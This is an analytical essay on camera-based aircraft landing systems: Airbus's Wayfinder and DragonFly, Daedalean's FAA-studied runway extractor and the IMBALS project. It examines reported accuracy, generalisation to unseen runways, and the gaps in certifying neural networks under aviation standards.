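Wayfinder started from the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), a standard design for finding objects in images. Its convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, turn the picture into several grids of features, some fine and some coarse. Each grid cell has a fixed set of boxes of different shapes. For every box, the network outputs a score for each class of object and four adjustments to the box's position and size. The software keeps the best-scoring boxes and discards others that largely overlap them. SSD needs only one pass over the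 image, which makes it fast enough for video.

SSD outputs only boxes and their classes. Airbus describes its version as highly modified, with three more outputs for the distance, the localizer deviation and the glideslope deviation. Each of the five has its own final layers, called a head, on top of layers that all of them share. Training a network of this kind normally means reducing a weighted sum of the errors,

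L = L(box) + L(class) + a · L(distance) + b · L(localizer) + c · L(glideslope),

where a, b and c set how much each of the added tasks counts. The shared layers have to extract features that serve every task, which makes it harder for the network to memorise peculiarities of the training images that help with only one. The disadvantage is that a change meant to improve one output can make another worse. Airbus published neither its weights nor a comparison with separate networks.

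An image alone does not determine these outputs. The distance depends on the runway's true size, as it does in pose estimation. The glideslope deviation depends on the runway's published approach path. If two runways look identical in the image but one has a 3-degree path and the other a 3.5-degree path, the correct outputs differ by half a degree. Airbus planned to give the network runway dimensions, airport layouts and unusual glideslopes as extra inputs. Until then, the network had to assume typical values or recognise particular runways from training.

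The network also processed each image separately. The team considered adding recurrent layers, which carry information from one image to the next, so that the network could make use of how smoothly an aircraft's position changes.

### The reported accuracy

Airbus reported that, on synthetic images, the network reliably detected the runway from several miles away and typically estimated its distance to within a few percent. A 3% error at 6 kilometres is 180 metres. Its deviation estimates needed more work. Although the network was trained only on synthetic images, Airbus said it performed "surprisingly well" on real ones, but gave no figures.

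Airbus did not say how many images it tested, how widely the errors varied or which airports it used. The omission of the airports matters most because of the ambiguity in runway size. If the test approaches used the same simulated runways as the training data, the network could have memorised each runway's width, in which case the error of a few percent would not hold at a new airport.

For the deviations, Airbus explained that even an error of 0.1 degrees is a lot when the whole glideslope range is 0.7 degrees either side of the path. It did not say that 0.1 degrees was the measured error. The height that corresponds to an angle is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle, so the same error shrinks as the aircraft approaches:

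| Distance to aiming point | Height on a 3° path | Height error from 0.1° | Height error from 0.7° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 314 m | 10 m | 73 m |
| 3 km | 157 m | 5 m | 37 m |
| 1.2 km | 63 m | 2 m | 15 m |

The last row is close to the 60-metre decision height of a category I approach. A constant error of 0.1 degrees does little harm there, because the aircraft flies a slightly steeper or shallower line to the same aiming point. A changing error is worse. If it swings from 0.1 degrees too high to 0.1 degrees too low within a second, the aircraft appears to have dropped 4 metres, and an autopilot acting on the reading would pull up.

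The localizer deviation leaves less room for error near the ground, because its angle is measured from an antenna beyond the far end of the runway. If the antenna is 3 kilometres past the touchdown point, an error of 0.1 degrees still puts the aircraft 5 metres to one side when it lands.

Such accuracy is hard to reach. The aircraft's angle above the runway equals the angle the camera sees between the horizon and the aiming point. For the camera in the example, 0.1 degrees is less than four pixels. In haze the horizon may not be visible, and the network must then infer the angle from the shape of a runway only a few dozen pixels across.

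### The first measured result

Airbus's own aircraft let Wayfinder gather real images cheaply. The Baron first flew for the project on 28 July 2020, from Palo Alto to Salinas in California, where it made three approaches. Acubed's *Project Wayfinder Flight Test Campaign* lists the stable weather at Palo Alto among the reasons for basing the aircraft there. Stable weather makes a flight programme more efficient but narrows the range of conditions in the data.

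By the end of 2020 the team had collected millions of images around the San Francisco Bay Area. In Acubed's *The Short and the Long of It*, Carlo Dal Mutto reports the only measured result on real flights that the team has published. The software met accuracy requirements derived from category III guidance more than 90% of the time on the validation set and slightly less often on the test set. Dal Mutto acknowledges that the system did not quite reach its target.

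Acubed kept the validation set from its machine learning team during development and scored the system on it only once, so the engineers could not tune the network to it. (Most researchers call such held-back data the test set.) The network did a little better on the hidden data, although networks usually do a little worse. The hidden flights may have been easier, or the difference may be chance. Outsiders cannot tell which without the two percentages or the number of flights.

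The requirements and the pattern of the failures are also unpublished. In a two-minute approach, 10% is 12 seconds. If the failures are single bad images scattered among good ones, a filter that combines the camera with inertial sensors could smooth them out. No filter will help if they come together just before touchdown, or if nine approaches in ten are perfect and the tenth is wrong throughout. The 10% figure therefore cannot be compared with EASA's limit for touchdown errors, which is measured per landing.

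Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings*, an undated request for airports to admit the Baron, gives a lower target, the accuracy of a category I ILS without ground equipment. In category I conditions a camera has a chance of seeing the runway, because the pilots must see it too. But accurate guidance down to the decision height does not yet show that the system can handle the flare and touchdown, which are part of the landings the title refers to.

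### Day and night in one network

At night a runway has almost none of the features the first network learned. Rows of lights replace the painted edges, and the lights leading up to the runway come in several patterns. In 2021 the team flew at night, into the sun, and under low cloud. It also rendered synthetic night images, including some of runway 30L at San Jose, using new models of the runway lights.

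Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night* describes a single network trained on real and synthetic images from both day and night. The article claims that the network works "seamlessly" in both conditions, but it shows only one example image of the output and gives no error figures for day, night or the two combined. The team was still developing ways to measure generalisation, and it named sun flare, cloud and rain as the next conditions to cover. One combined network is simpler to maintain than two, but separate scores for day and night would be especially useful, because an average could hide a weakness at night if most of the test images came from daytime.

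The day-and-night network detected runways and their features and passed them to a further stage that located the aircraft. This suggests that Wayfinder had moved away from having one network output the deviations directly. Later papers with authors from Airbus take the same approach. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) and *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a network finds points on the runway and estimates how uncertain each one is, and a geometric solver then calculates the aircraft's position. The solver can use the runway's true width and published glideslope, which removes ambiguities that the first network had to resolve by guessing.

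### More images, and the same airports

A test of generalisation needs airports that are not in the network's training data. In 2021 the team took both training and test data from its Bay Area flights, which covered most of the local airports and visited the same runways repeatedly. Two approaches to one runway on different days share its markings, its surroundings and the slope of the ground. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the score partly measures how well the network has memorised that runway. Acubed did not say how it divided the flights. It published *The Next Phase of Data Collection* in 2023, when flights expanded across the United States. In it, Wayfinder's head, Arne Stoschek, acknowledged that the models had been "limited to the specific geometry and surroundings of this one location", which was also where the result of over 90% came from.

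Over the following four months the Baron visited more than 100 airports, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2024). By January 2024 the research had reached level 3 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, a level Acubed equates with proof of concept. An earlier version of the software had guided an A350 to the ground nearly four years before that.

In 2025 Acubed began flying a larger aircraft, a King Air C90 with seven cameras in the nose and three in the tail. Acubed's *Flying High and Collecting Data in the Sky* explains that the top of the tail is about 14 feet (4.3 metres) above the ground, roughly level with the belly of an Airbus A320, so the tail cameras capture a view of the ground much like an airliner's. The Baron's images of taxiing and touchdown showed the runway from a lower viewpoint than an A320's.

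In 2025, King Air Magazine reported totals of more than 1,800 approaches and almost 23 million images from nearly 200 airports. Labelling that many images by hand would take at least 760,000 hours at the rate Acubed gave, so nearly all the labels must come from telemetry. As with the ATTOL landings, the image count overstates the evidence, because there are close to 13,000 images for each approach and about nine approaches for each airport. A test on new runways could draw on at most 200 airports, minus those the team used for training.

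Acubed chose airports that A320s use, including the busiest in the country. This matches where most aircraft fly, since 90% of them operate at fewer than 10% of airports, according to Stoschek (2025) in *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems*. But busy American airports generally already have an instrument landing system. Airports without one are the least represented in the data, and they may have narrower runways, more worn paint and less orderly surroundings.

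In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) show how Airbus researchers now avoid the problem of repeated airports. They selected 6,730 training images from a private collection of real approaches, covering 230 approaches to 95 airports. That is about 29 images per approach instead of thousands. They tested the network on 683 images from 10 other airports and used a third group of 10 airports to make choices during development. The network marks the runway's edges as well as its corners, because the near corners leave the picture shortly before landing while the edges remain in view. The researchers did not evaluate the error in the aircraft's position, so the study does not establish how accurately the system would guide an aircraft to a new runway.

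### Elephants and eclipses

Acubed expects to need a large volume of data at first, then more variety as the network improves, and finally rare cases, because a mature network already handles everything else. Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* gives the example of an elephant on the runway, which has happened at an African airport.

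Flying more approaches is a poor way to collect such rare events. If something happens once in 100,000 landings, the chance of meeting it even once in 1,800 approaches is below 2%. A runway detector may also draw a correct box around a runway with an elephant on it and still guide the aircraft into the elephant. Avoiding that requires a second learned component that looks for obstacles. Acubed's *Advancing Airfield Safety* describes 1.3 million images that the company recorded for this purpose while taxiing at Dallas-Fort Worth over three days. The images show service vehicles, other aircraft and possible debris, all at that one airport.

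For everything else the team relies on simulation. It has added lens flare, a solar eclipse, snow in San Francisco and obstacles on the runway to its synthetic data. Engineers can render only what they have thought of, and someone must also show that a network reacts to the rendered version as it would to the real thing. Smith said the plan was to compare real and synthetic data "in enough cases for a regulator to find acceptable". Neither he nor Acubed has said how many cases that would be. Stoschek's 2025 presentation includes slides on mass statistical testing and failure analysis, but he marked their data as examples to illustrate the principle. The team can collect real data for this comparison by flying an ordinary approach in haze, but there is hardly any real footage of an obstacle such as an elephant.

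## 2020–2022: the certification gaps that regulators and industry named

More landing approaches and better simulated images could have improved Wayfinder's neural network, but they could not have made it certifiable by the methods of the time. Those methods assume that engineers write a program to meet requirements, whereas a neural network's weights are numbers set by training. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators and manufacturers published several analyses of the problems with applying these methods to learned components.

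EASA began by working with Daedalean, the Swiss company whose design Cappi and colleagues adapted. EASA presented their joint 2020 report as a study of the challenges that neural networks pose in aviation. The report used Daedalean's landing system as its worked example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers a second joint project, which ended in May 2021 and dealt with flight hardware, explanations and safety assessment.

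The certification group of DEEL, a French-Canadian research project on dependable learning, wrote a white paper in Toulouse called *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021). The group's members came from Airbus, ONERA, Thales, Safran and several railway and car companies. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* traces the certification problem to two differences from ordinary software: learning involves chance, and data rather than instructions determine what the trained system does.

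G-34/WG-114, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, published a statement of concerns in April 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a study Daedalean carried out with the FAA, describes the statement as a review of existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems that assesses whether they suit machine learning. The study is the fullest public account of a system comparable to ATTOL's.

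Balduzzi and colleagues call the findings of all these groups compatible, but the groups were not independent. An EASA expert, Guillaume Soudain, co-wrote the second joint report and reviewed the white paper, and some members of the DEEL group also sat on the standards committee. Daedalean, which hoped to sell its system, helped devise the process that the FAA study then used to assess that system.

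### A landing system open to inspection

Daedalean designed its system for small private aircraft in daylight and good visibility. It gives guidance from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres) before the runway threshold, so it covers neither the flare nor the touchdown.

A camera under the wing takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One network finds runways in the whole image, and ordinary software tracks them. Once the crew has selected a runway, the software crops the image around it and resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the runway extractor, reduces this crop to six numbers: the two coordinates of the vanishing point where the runway's side lines would meet, three angles, and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold. A formula converts these numbers and the runway's true width, taken from a database, into the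 aircraft's pose. A filter then smooths the poses over time.

Balduzzi and colleagues chose these numbers rather than the runway's four corners because trees can hide a corner and a small error in locating one can greatly change the estimated altitude.

The extractor consists of four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each network estimates the six numbers and their uncertainty. The software combines the four estimates and treats differences between them as a further sign of uncertainty.

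Such a system needs more evidence when no pilot is monitoring it. Balduzzi and colleagues rate wrong guidance without any warning as a major failure if a pilot can see the runway, because the pilot will notice and correct the approach. The guidance function then needs assurance level C. In an aircraft that lands itself, they rate the same failure as catastrophic because the aircraft could fly into the ground, so the function needs level A.

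### What is a runway, in pixels?

No requirement can define what a runway looks like in the way that a requirement for flare software can name every condition that starts the flare. In their sample requirements, Balduzzi and colleagues say the extractor must work when image brightness is between 30 and 140, contrast is between 25 and 95, and sharpness is above 4.5, all of which a program can measure. For the main task, they ask only that it output the geometry of "a runway within the image". They could hardly have been more precise, because engineers who could write down which pixels make up a runway would not need a learned component.

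During one test flight, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. This is an obvious mistake to a person, but none of the numerical ranges in the specification rules it out. In practice, the training images supply the missing part of the specification, so a reviewer has to judge whether hundreds of thousands of images together define "runway".

Balduzzi and colleagues suggest adding a description that software extracts from many unlabelled images. This could capture features that nobody thought to list, but they concede it would be harder to interpret than explicit ranges.

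### Weights without requirements

DO-178C requires engineers to trace code back to requirements. They cannot do this for a neural network's weights, because no requirement determines why a weight has one value rather than another. Each of the extractor's four networks has about 2.25 million weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues accept that people cannot inspect or understand them individually.

Daedalean permanently stored every recording, annotation and trained network, each with a digital fingerprint of the files used to make it. An inspector could use these records to trace a network back to the flights that supplied its images, but not to learn what any of its weights is for.

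Structural coverage loses its value for a similar reason. The code that runs a network repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image can execute every statement. Coverage would be complete even if the weights were random and the network had never learned to find a runway.

Balduzzi and colleagues keep DO-178C for the code that runs the network and add evidence about the data and the training:

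| Evidence for ordinary software | Added evidence for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Software requirements and source code | Data requirements, training images and weights |
| Review and analysis of the code | Analysis of the network's performance |
| Tests written from requirements | A separate set of test images, run on the training computer and on the flight computer |
| Measurement of how much code the tests exercise | Analysis of how well the test images cover the operating conditions |

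The last row replaces a question that has a definite answer with one that depends on judgement. A tool can list every statement in a program, but nobody can do the same for the conditions in which a runway may appear.

### Images that may not match operations

The team trained and checked the extractor on more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. People labelled the real images by hand, taking about 20 seconds per image. To measure coverage, the engineers divided each of three position measurements into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 combinations, and found images for about 700 of them. Most of the empty combinations were too dangerous to fly.

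This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Including pitch, roll and yaw would create a million combinations, and 200,000 images could cover at most a fifth of them, even without counting weather or scenery. The data also lacked deserts, had too little bad weather, and included no runway wider than 50 metres, although some large airports have runways 60 metres wide.

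Besides coverage, the method needs the images to be representative, meaning that conditions appear in them about as often as they do in service. These aims conflict because pilots fly most approaches close to the ideal path, so a representative set contains very few images from the edges of the approach cone, where a failure may be most dangerous.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how a network performs on runways unlike those in its data. The table gives the extractor's errors partway through training. The last column shows how often the vertical error stayed within one standard deviation, as estimated by the network. This should be about 68% of the time if the errors are normally distributed.

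| Images | Vertical position of vanishing point, median / 95th percentile | Left-right angle, median / 95th percentile | Vertical errors within stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images held back from the training data | 1.6 / 16.8 pixels | 0.4° / 1.8° | 73% |
| Separate approaches to a known runway in Florida | 1.3 / 6.4 pixels | 0.4° / 1.1° | 54% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 16.8 / 292 pixels | 1.7° / 6.6° | 23% |

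The median vertical error was ten times larger on new runways than on the random images, some of which were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it trained on. The left-right angle also matters because the computed pose is fairly sensitive to it. The larger error on new runways is direct evidence, from a similar system, that success at familiar airports can hide poor performance elsewhere. That possibility is the main doubt about ATTOL's landings at Toulouse.

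### Small changes and unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can read ordinary software to find the exact value at which its output changes, such as the height that starts the flare, but they cannot tell in advance from a network's weights which changes in an image will matter. A raindrop on the lens, a shadow across the threshold markings or a slightly different exposure could shift the computed edge of the runway. Delseny and colleagues list robustness, the ability to withstand such changes, among their seven main challenges.

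Testing every small change to an image is impossible. An extractor crop contains 49,152 colour values. If each may rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the number of possible versions has more than 23,000 digits. Balduzzi and colleagues said a full assessment would still have to study sensitivity to small changes.

An image may also be completely unlike anything in the training data. The network still outputs six numbers, even if the crop contains a river. Engineers call such an image out of distribution and need a monitor to recognise it and withhold the guidance.

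Daedalean's monitor relied on the uncertainty that the four networks computed. The team tested it on false detections from earlier flights, where the first network had marked something other than a runway. At the chosen threshold, recall was 96.4% and precision 98.6%. These figures appear to mean that the monitor accepted 96.4% of real runway crops and that 1.4% of the crops it accepted contained no runway, judging by how the two figures move as the threshold changes. They are probably optimistic, because the team chose the threshold using the same results, and they cover only one kind of unfamiliar image.

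On new runways, the network's stated uncertainty covered only 23% of the vertical errors instead of 68% (last column of the table), so it was overconfident where it was least accurate. Coverage was also 23% at Brno in the Czech Republic, although the training data included other approaches to that runway. Across all the data, the combined uncertainty of the four networks tended to be too large, so an average can hide overconfidence at particular airports.

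Running four networks helps only if they do not all make the same mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to justify this assumption, and Knight and Leveson's experiments with separately written programs give reason to doubt it. Daedalean's four networks had even more in common than those programs, since they shared a design and had similar training.

### Reasons that nobody can read

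An investigator can find out why hand-written software started a flare by following the conditions in the code, but following the millions of multiplications behind a neural network's answer does not explain why the network gave it. The network might locate a runway by its edges, or by a neighbouring taxiway that appeared in most of the training images. Both methods would work equally well until the aircraft flew to an airport without such a taxiway.

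Balduzzi and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by blurring a small square of the crop, moving it across the image and recording how much the computed pose changed. The pose depended mainly on the runway's corners and edges and on the horizon. In a second test, they blurred either the runway or everything around it. Blurring the runway nearly always harmed the pose estimate more, with a few exceptions that they marked for further study. They note that such tests provide evidence that the network uses the right features but don't guarantee that it will work on new images.

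The design offers a more practical kind of explanation by drawing the extractor's result over the camera image as lines along the runway. If the lines fit the runway, the pose should be right, however the network arrived at them. This check depends on the database containing the correct runway width and on someone looking at the display. It therefore suits a system that advises a pilot much better than one that replaces the pilot.

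### From the training computer to the aircraft

Engineers usually train networks on graphics processors (GPUs). An aircraft needs hardware whose behaviour an authority can check, so the trained network often has to move to a different kind of chip. To make it fit or run faster, engineers may remove some connections or store the weights with fewer digits. Each change slightly alters the calculation, so the network in the aircraft is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that the performance guarantees still hold after this move.

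One solution is to repeat the evaluation on the flight computer with the same images. Balduzzi and colleagues note that this reduces the need to prove that every conversion step preserved the network's behaviour. Repeating the evaluation does not show whether the chip itself is acceptable. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), the web page for the joint report, describes an appendix on whether GPUs can comply with two sets of European guidance for airborne hardware. The appendix was confidential until January 2024.

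Daedalean's test aircraft still carried a GPU, which was too slow for the task. The system could search for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds, and the software estimated the runway's position between searches. When the pilot turned sharply, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. Measuring the network's accuracy on stored images could not have revealed this failure.

ATTOL's image processing also ran on equipment below avionics grade, so certification would have required Airbus to move the software and evaluate it again.

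### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of aircraft systems as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side until they reach the code, and verification moves up the right side, from individual parts to the whole system. In their first project, EASA and Daedalean extended the V into a W, which adds steps for data and training. They used the term "learning assurance" for the evidence it produces.

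A team starts with the conventional requirements, then collects and labels images that match the operating conditions and divides them into training, validation and test sets. Before training, it chooses the designs to try, the error measures and the values the network must reach. It then trains a network, scores it on the validation images, adjusts the design and tries again. At the middle peak of the W, the team scores the chosen network on the previously unused test images and studies where and why it fails.

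In the second half, the team first moves the network to the flight computer. They repeat the evaluation there and check speed, memory use and the connection to the rest of the software. Independent reviewers then confirm that the data suited the requirements and that no test images leaked into training. The W ends with conventional verification of the whole system.

The test images must be kept separate because engineers learn from every score they see. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with four attempts to train the network that finds the runway. The first network memorised its training images, the second learned too little, and the third fell short of the target. The engineers used each result to guide the next attempt, and the fourth succeeded. By then the validation images had influenced the network, so its score on them was no longer an unbiased test.

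The FAA study did not complete the W-shaped development process. Daedalean collected no labelled test set because of the time and money required, and used the validation images instead. The flight software was also a prototype that did not meet DO-178C. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their work as a detailed overview rather than a full certification exercise.

The process requires developers to show, at a fixed point, that their images are representative and their network is robust. Following it does not close the gaps by itself, because the developer and the authority must still agree on how much evidence is enough.

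### What a generalisation bound promises

Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error in a learned component. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right answer, the training images are only a sample of all possible images, and the training procedure may stop before it finds the best weights. A generalisation bound deals mainly with the second. It puts an upper limit on how much worse a network may perform on new images than on the ones used to measure it. EASA calls such a guarantee a crucial characteristic of learning assurance.

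A typical bound has the form

P(E(new) − E(measured) < ε) > 1 − δ.

Here E is the average error, ε is the largest gap the bound allows, and δ is the chance that the sample was unrepresentative enough for the bound to fail. The bound applies only if the new images come from the same distribution as the measured ones, so a bound calculated from images taken on clear days gives no guarantee for fog.

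Some bounds are calculated from the complexity of the network and the amount of training data, and need no further images. For large networks they are very loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% on a standard collection of photographs, for a network that scored 65% when tested. A guarantee that low, though correct, is useless for a landing system.

They therefore used a bound that depends only on evaluation. If the errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, then over n independent images

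gap ≤ √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n,

where erf⁻¹ is a standard function that converts a probability into a distance from the average. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a σ of less than 5 and a million images, and accepted a total risk of one in ten million that any of their bounds would be wrong. The factor √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is then about 5.76, so the gap is at most 5.76 × 5 / 1,000, or 0.029.

The errors here are given as multiples of the networks' own estimated standard deviation. A mean of 0.28, for example, is an average error of just over a quarter of that standard deviation.

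| Extractor output | Measured mean | Guaranteed range for the mean | Measured spread | Guaranteed range for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.74 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.58 | 0.38 to 0.74 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.65 | 0.46 to 0.79 |
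| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Distance to threshold | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.86 |

These ranges are narrow enough to use in designing the filter that smooths the poses, but they assume a test set of a million images that did not exist. Balduzzi and colleagues took the averages from their validation images and state that they assumed a million test images would have given the same values. The six validation sets held about 12,000 images in total. With that many images, the gap grows from 0.029 to 0.26, about as large as the biggest mean in the table.

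Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of approaches and about six weeks of work by 20 annotators, and the images would not be independent. Forty-six hours is roughly 1,840 approaches of 90 seconds each, and if each approach counts as one trial, the gap is 0.67. That figure rests on a very cautious assumption about σ. With the largest spread in the table's guaranteed ranges, 0.86, the gap would fall to about 0.12, so more flying could fix this weakness.

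More seriously, Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. A guarantee for new runways has to include the runway on which the network did badly, so the calculation only illustrates the method for runways where the network already worked.

Even a perfect bound would describe the average and spread of the errors, but a catastrophic failure depends on the rare, very large error. As with ATTOL's touchdown points, a normal curve is a poor guide to such errors, because Daedalean's errors departed from it mostly at the extremes.

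### Two flights in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated the system to the FAA on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182 flying along Florida's Atlantic coast. Two flights included eighteen approaches, not counting the final landings. A pilot flew the aircraft throughout while the system displayed its guidance, so these flights did not test closed-loop control as ATTOL's did. The team also switched off the unfinished monitor for unfamiliar images.

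Eleven of the eighteen approaches were to runways at Sebastian that were in the training data. The system gave usable guidance except for brief interruptions when the pilot deliberately turned hard. On the first approach, it detected the runway at 1.9 nautical miles and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path calculated from GPS.

That figure is hard to interpret. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the vertical angle from a point 1 kilometre beyond the threshold and put the uncertainty of the GPS position at 10 metres. That corresponds to almost 0.4 degrees at the point where the guidance ends, 560 metres before the threshold. The GPS reference was therefore too imprecise to show whether the system was accurate to 0.3 degrees in the last part of the approach, let alone to the 0.1 degrees that Airbus called a lot.

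The other seven approaches were to two runways at Vero Beach that the network had not been trained on. Five went well, including three with the sun shining into the camera. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. It detected that its uncertainty was too high and gave no guidance, which is safe when a pilot can take over. Two failures in seven approaches are consistent with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

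The database listed a slightly wrong width for one of the Vero Beach runways, so the system underestimated both distance and height. The angle stayed within 0.3 degrees because the two errors largely cancelled. A test that measured only deviations would have missed the mistake, which came from an ordinary database and not from the network.

The evidence from the evening is inconsistent. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system gave useful guidance on every approach to Sebastian as the light faded, first engaging 1 to 1.4 nautical miles out. They also record the FAA pilots' statement that the system failed to detect the runway in evening conditions when the pilots could see it. It did fail on the final landing, in low light well outside its stated limits. The two accounts agree if the pilots meant only that landing, but the study does not make this clear.

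The FAA released the study in May 2022. The system failed on two of seven approaches to new runways and, according to the study, needs further development for runways it has not seen. A summary on the aviation news site AVweb (2022) is more generous, describing robust performance on both trained and untrained runways in challenging conditions.

### Out of reach, but not refused

Any company would have faced some of these gaps in 2020, because no accepted method existed for tracing a neural network's weights to requirements, using code coverage to check its behaviour, or showing from a test set that a catastrophic error would occur less than once in a billion hours. Airbus could not have done these things, and neither could Daedalean, although Daedalean published far more about its system.

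Airbus's public evidence has other gaps. Daedalean listed the operating limits, the runways it used, the number of training approaches to most of them, the errors on unseen runways and the approaches that failed. Airbus could have published the same for ATTOL without any new theory, and its engineers may well hold such records. Releasing them would show how accurate the system was and how well it generalised, but an authority would still have no agreed way to judge the results.

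No public document shows that Airbus applied to certify ATTOL. It probably did not, since it presented ATTOL as a demonstrator project with certification still to come. EASA therefore probably never refused to certify it.

An application in 2020 would also have been too early, because EASA did not publish its first guidance for learned components until April 2021, almost ten months after ATTOL closed. That guidance covered only systems that assist a person, which included Daedalean's display for pilots but not a system that lands an airliner by itself.

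## 2020–2026: the Airbus demonstrators that followed ATTOL

When EASA published that guidance, Airbus UpNext was already working on a successor to ATTOL. It had launched DragonFly in November 2020 to find out whether such automation would be useful in everyday operations. The complications Airbus lists are bad weather, airfields without landing equipment, and approaches on which the aircraft lines up with the runway late. A late turn is difficult for a camera system because the system cannot measure the aircraft's deviations until the runway is in view, which leaves the autopilot less time to correct them.

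### Landing when a pilot cannot

In January 2023, Airbus announced that UpNext was testing three functions on an A350-1000: emergency diversion during cruise, automatic landing, and help with taxiing (Airbus, 2023). For the diversion, the team simulated an incapacitated crew member. The aircraft planned a new route that took account of flight zones, terrain and weather, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. On the ground at Toulouse-Blagnac, the system gave audio warnings of obstacles, helped to control speed, and guided the crew to the runway using an airport map.

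Emergencies are a stronger reason to develop vision-based landing than saving airports the cost of an ILS. If no pilot can fly, the aircraft may have to land at the nearest suitable runway even if it has no ILS. But this is also the hardest case to certify, because wrong guidance is a catastrophic failure when no pilot can correct it.

EASA's autoland specification does not let manufacturers discount a system's failure rate because crews use it on only a small share of their landings. Airbus and EASA would have to settle whether a system reserved for emergencies deserves different treatment. A manufacturer might argue that it does, because it would rarely be in use. If pilots became incapacitated on one flight in a million and the system failed in one landing in a thousand, both would happen on one flight in a billion.

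Airbus reported that the DragonFly technologies "were able to assist pilots" during landing, but did not give the number of landings, touchdown measurements or a count of failures, or say how much of the guidance came from cameras. In the same announcement, it said UpNext was launching a project to prepare the next generation of vision algorithms for landing and taxiing, so it evidently did not consider the existing ones finished. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that a landing function can work alongside route planning and communications better than the claim that a camera can guide the landing accurately.

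### A camera system on Airbus's test bench

IMBALS (IMage BAsed Landing Solutions), a research project funded by the European Union, published more about its results. It ran until December 2022 under ScioTeq, an avionics company, with the university KU Leuven and the companies (UN)MANNED and TEKEVER. The partners wanted to build certifiable image-processing equipment and use it to land a large passenger aircraft without precision landing aids on the ground.

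According to CORDIS's *IMage BAsed Landing Solutions*, Airbus wrote the functional requirements, supplied some of the video and tested prototypes on the bench for its Disruptive Cockpit, a design for future airliners.

KU Leuven wrote algorithms that find the runway and estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. (UN)MANNED rewrote them in its own programming language and ran them on a small computer of a kind that could be installed in an aircraft. The partners could then measure processing delays early and remove the worst. ScioTeq did a preliminary safety assessment to choose between possible architectures. CORDIS does not specify whether any of the image processing used machine learning.

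CORDIS's *Improving image processing for airplane landing systems* reports that, in clear weather, the equipment detected the runway from almost 6 kilometres away and gave accurate positions over the last 3 kilometres. The project's final report more favourably states that the equipment worked as specified from 6 kilometres until the flare. Both accounts can be true if the specification allowed larger errors further out.

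Geometry gives a good reason to allow them. A runway of width W at distance Z spans w = f · W / Z pixels, so an error of one pixel in w changes the estimated distance by about

Z² / (f · W).

Halving the distance quarters the error. For the camera in the earlier examples, with a focal length of 2,120 pixels and a runway 45 metres wide, the error falls from about 380 metres at 6 kilometres to 94 metres at 3 kilometres. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers those last 3 kilometres in about 43 seconds, so another source of guidance would have to have it close to the right path by then.

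The partners stopped work on the equipment in November 2022 because the project was about to end. They had identified ways to support the touchdown and the roll along the runway but had no time to implement them. The results therefore do not cover the part of the landing where EASA's touchdown limits apply.

Airbus found that an autopilot could use the guidance to land. The partners tested with flight simulators and recorded video. Because recorded video does not change when the autopilot steers, the closed-loop evidence must come from simulated images. The recordings show that the image processing also works on real images. ATTOL had demonstrated closed-loop control in a real aircraft two years earlier.

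IMBALS reached level 4 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, narrowly missing its target of level 5. The partners said this was because the equipment worked in too narrow a range of conditions and because they had not tested it enough on real video with reliable metadata, including the aircraft's position when the camera took each image. Without that position, an engineer can see that a computed outline fits the runway but cannot calculate the error in position. Wayfinder needed the same information to label its images.

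ScioTeq named fog, rain and snow, which also limit human sight, as key limitations of the system, and hoped that infrared cameras and other sensors would eventually help. KU Leuven extended its software to infrared images and TEKEVER recorded infrared footage, but the detection distance CORDIS reports applies only to clear weather.

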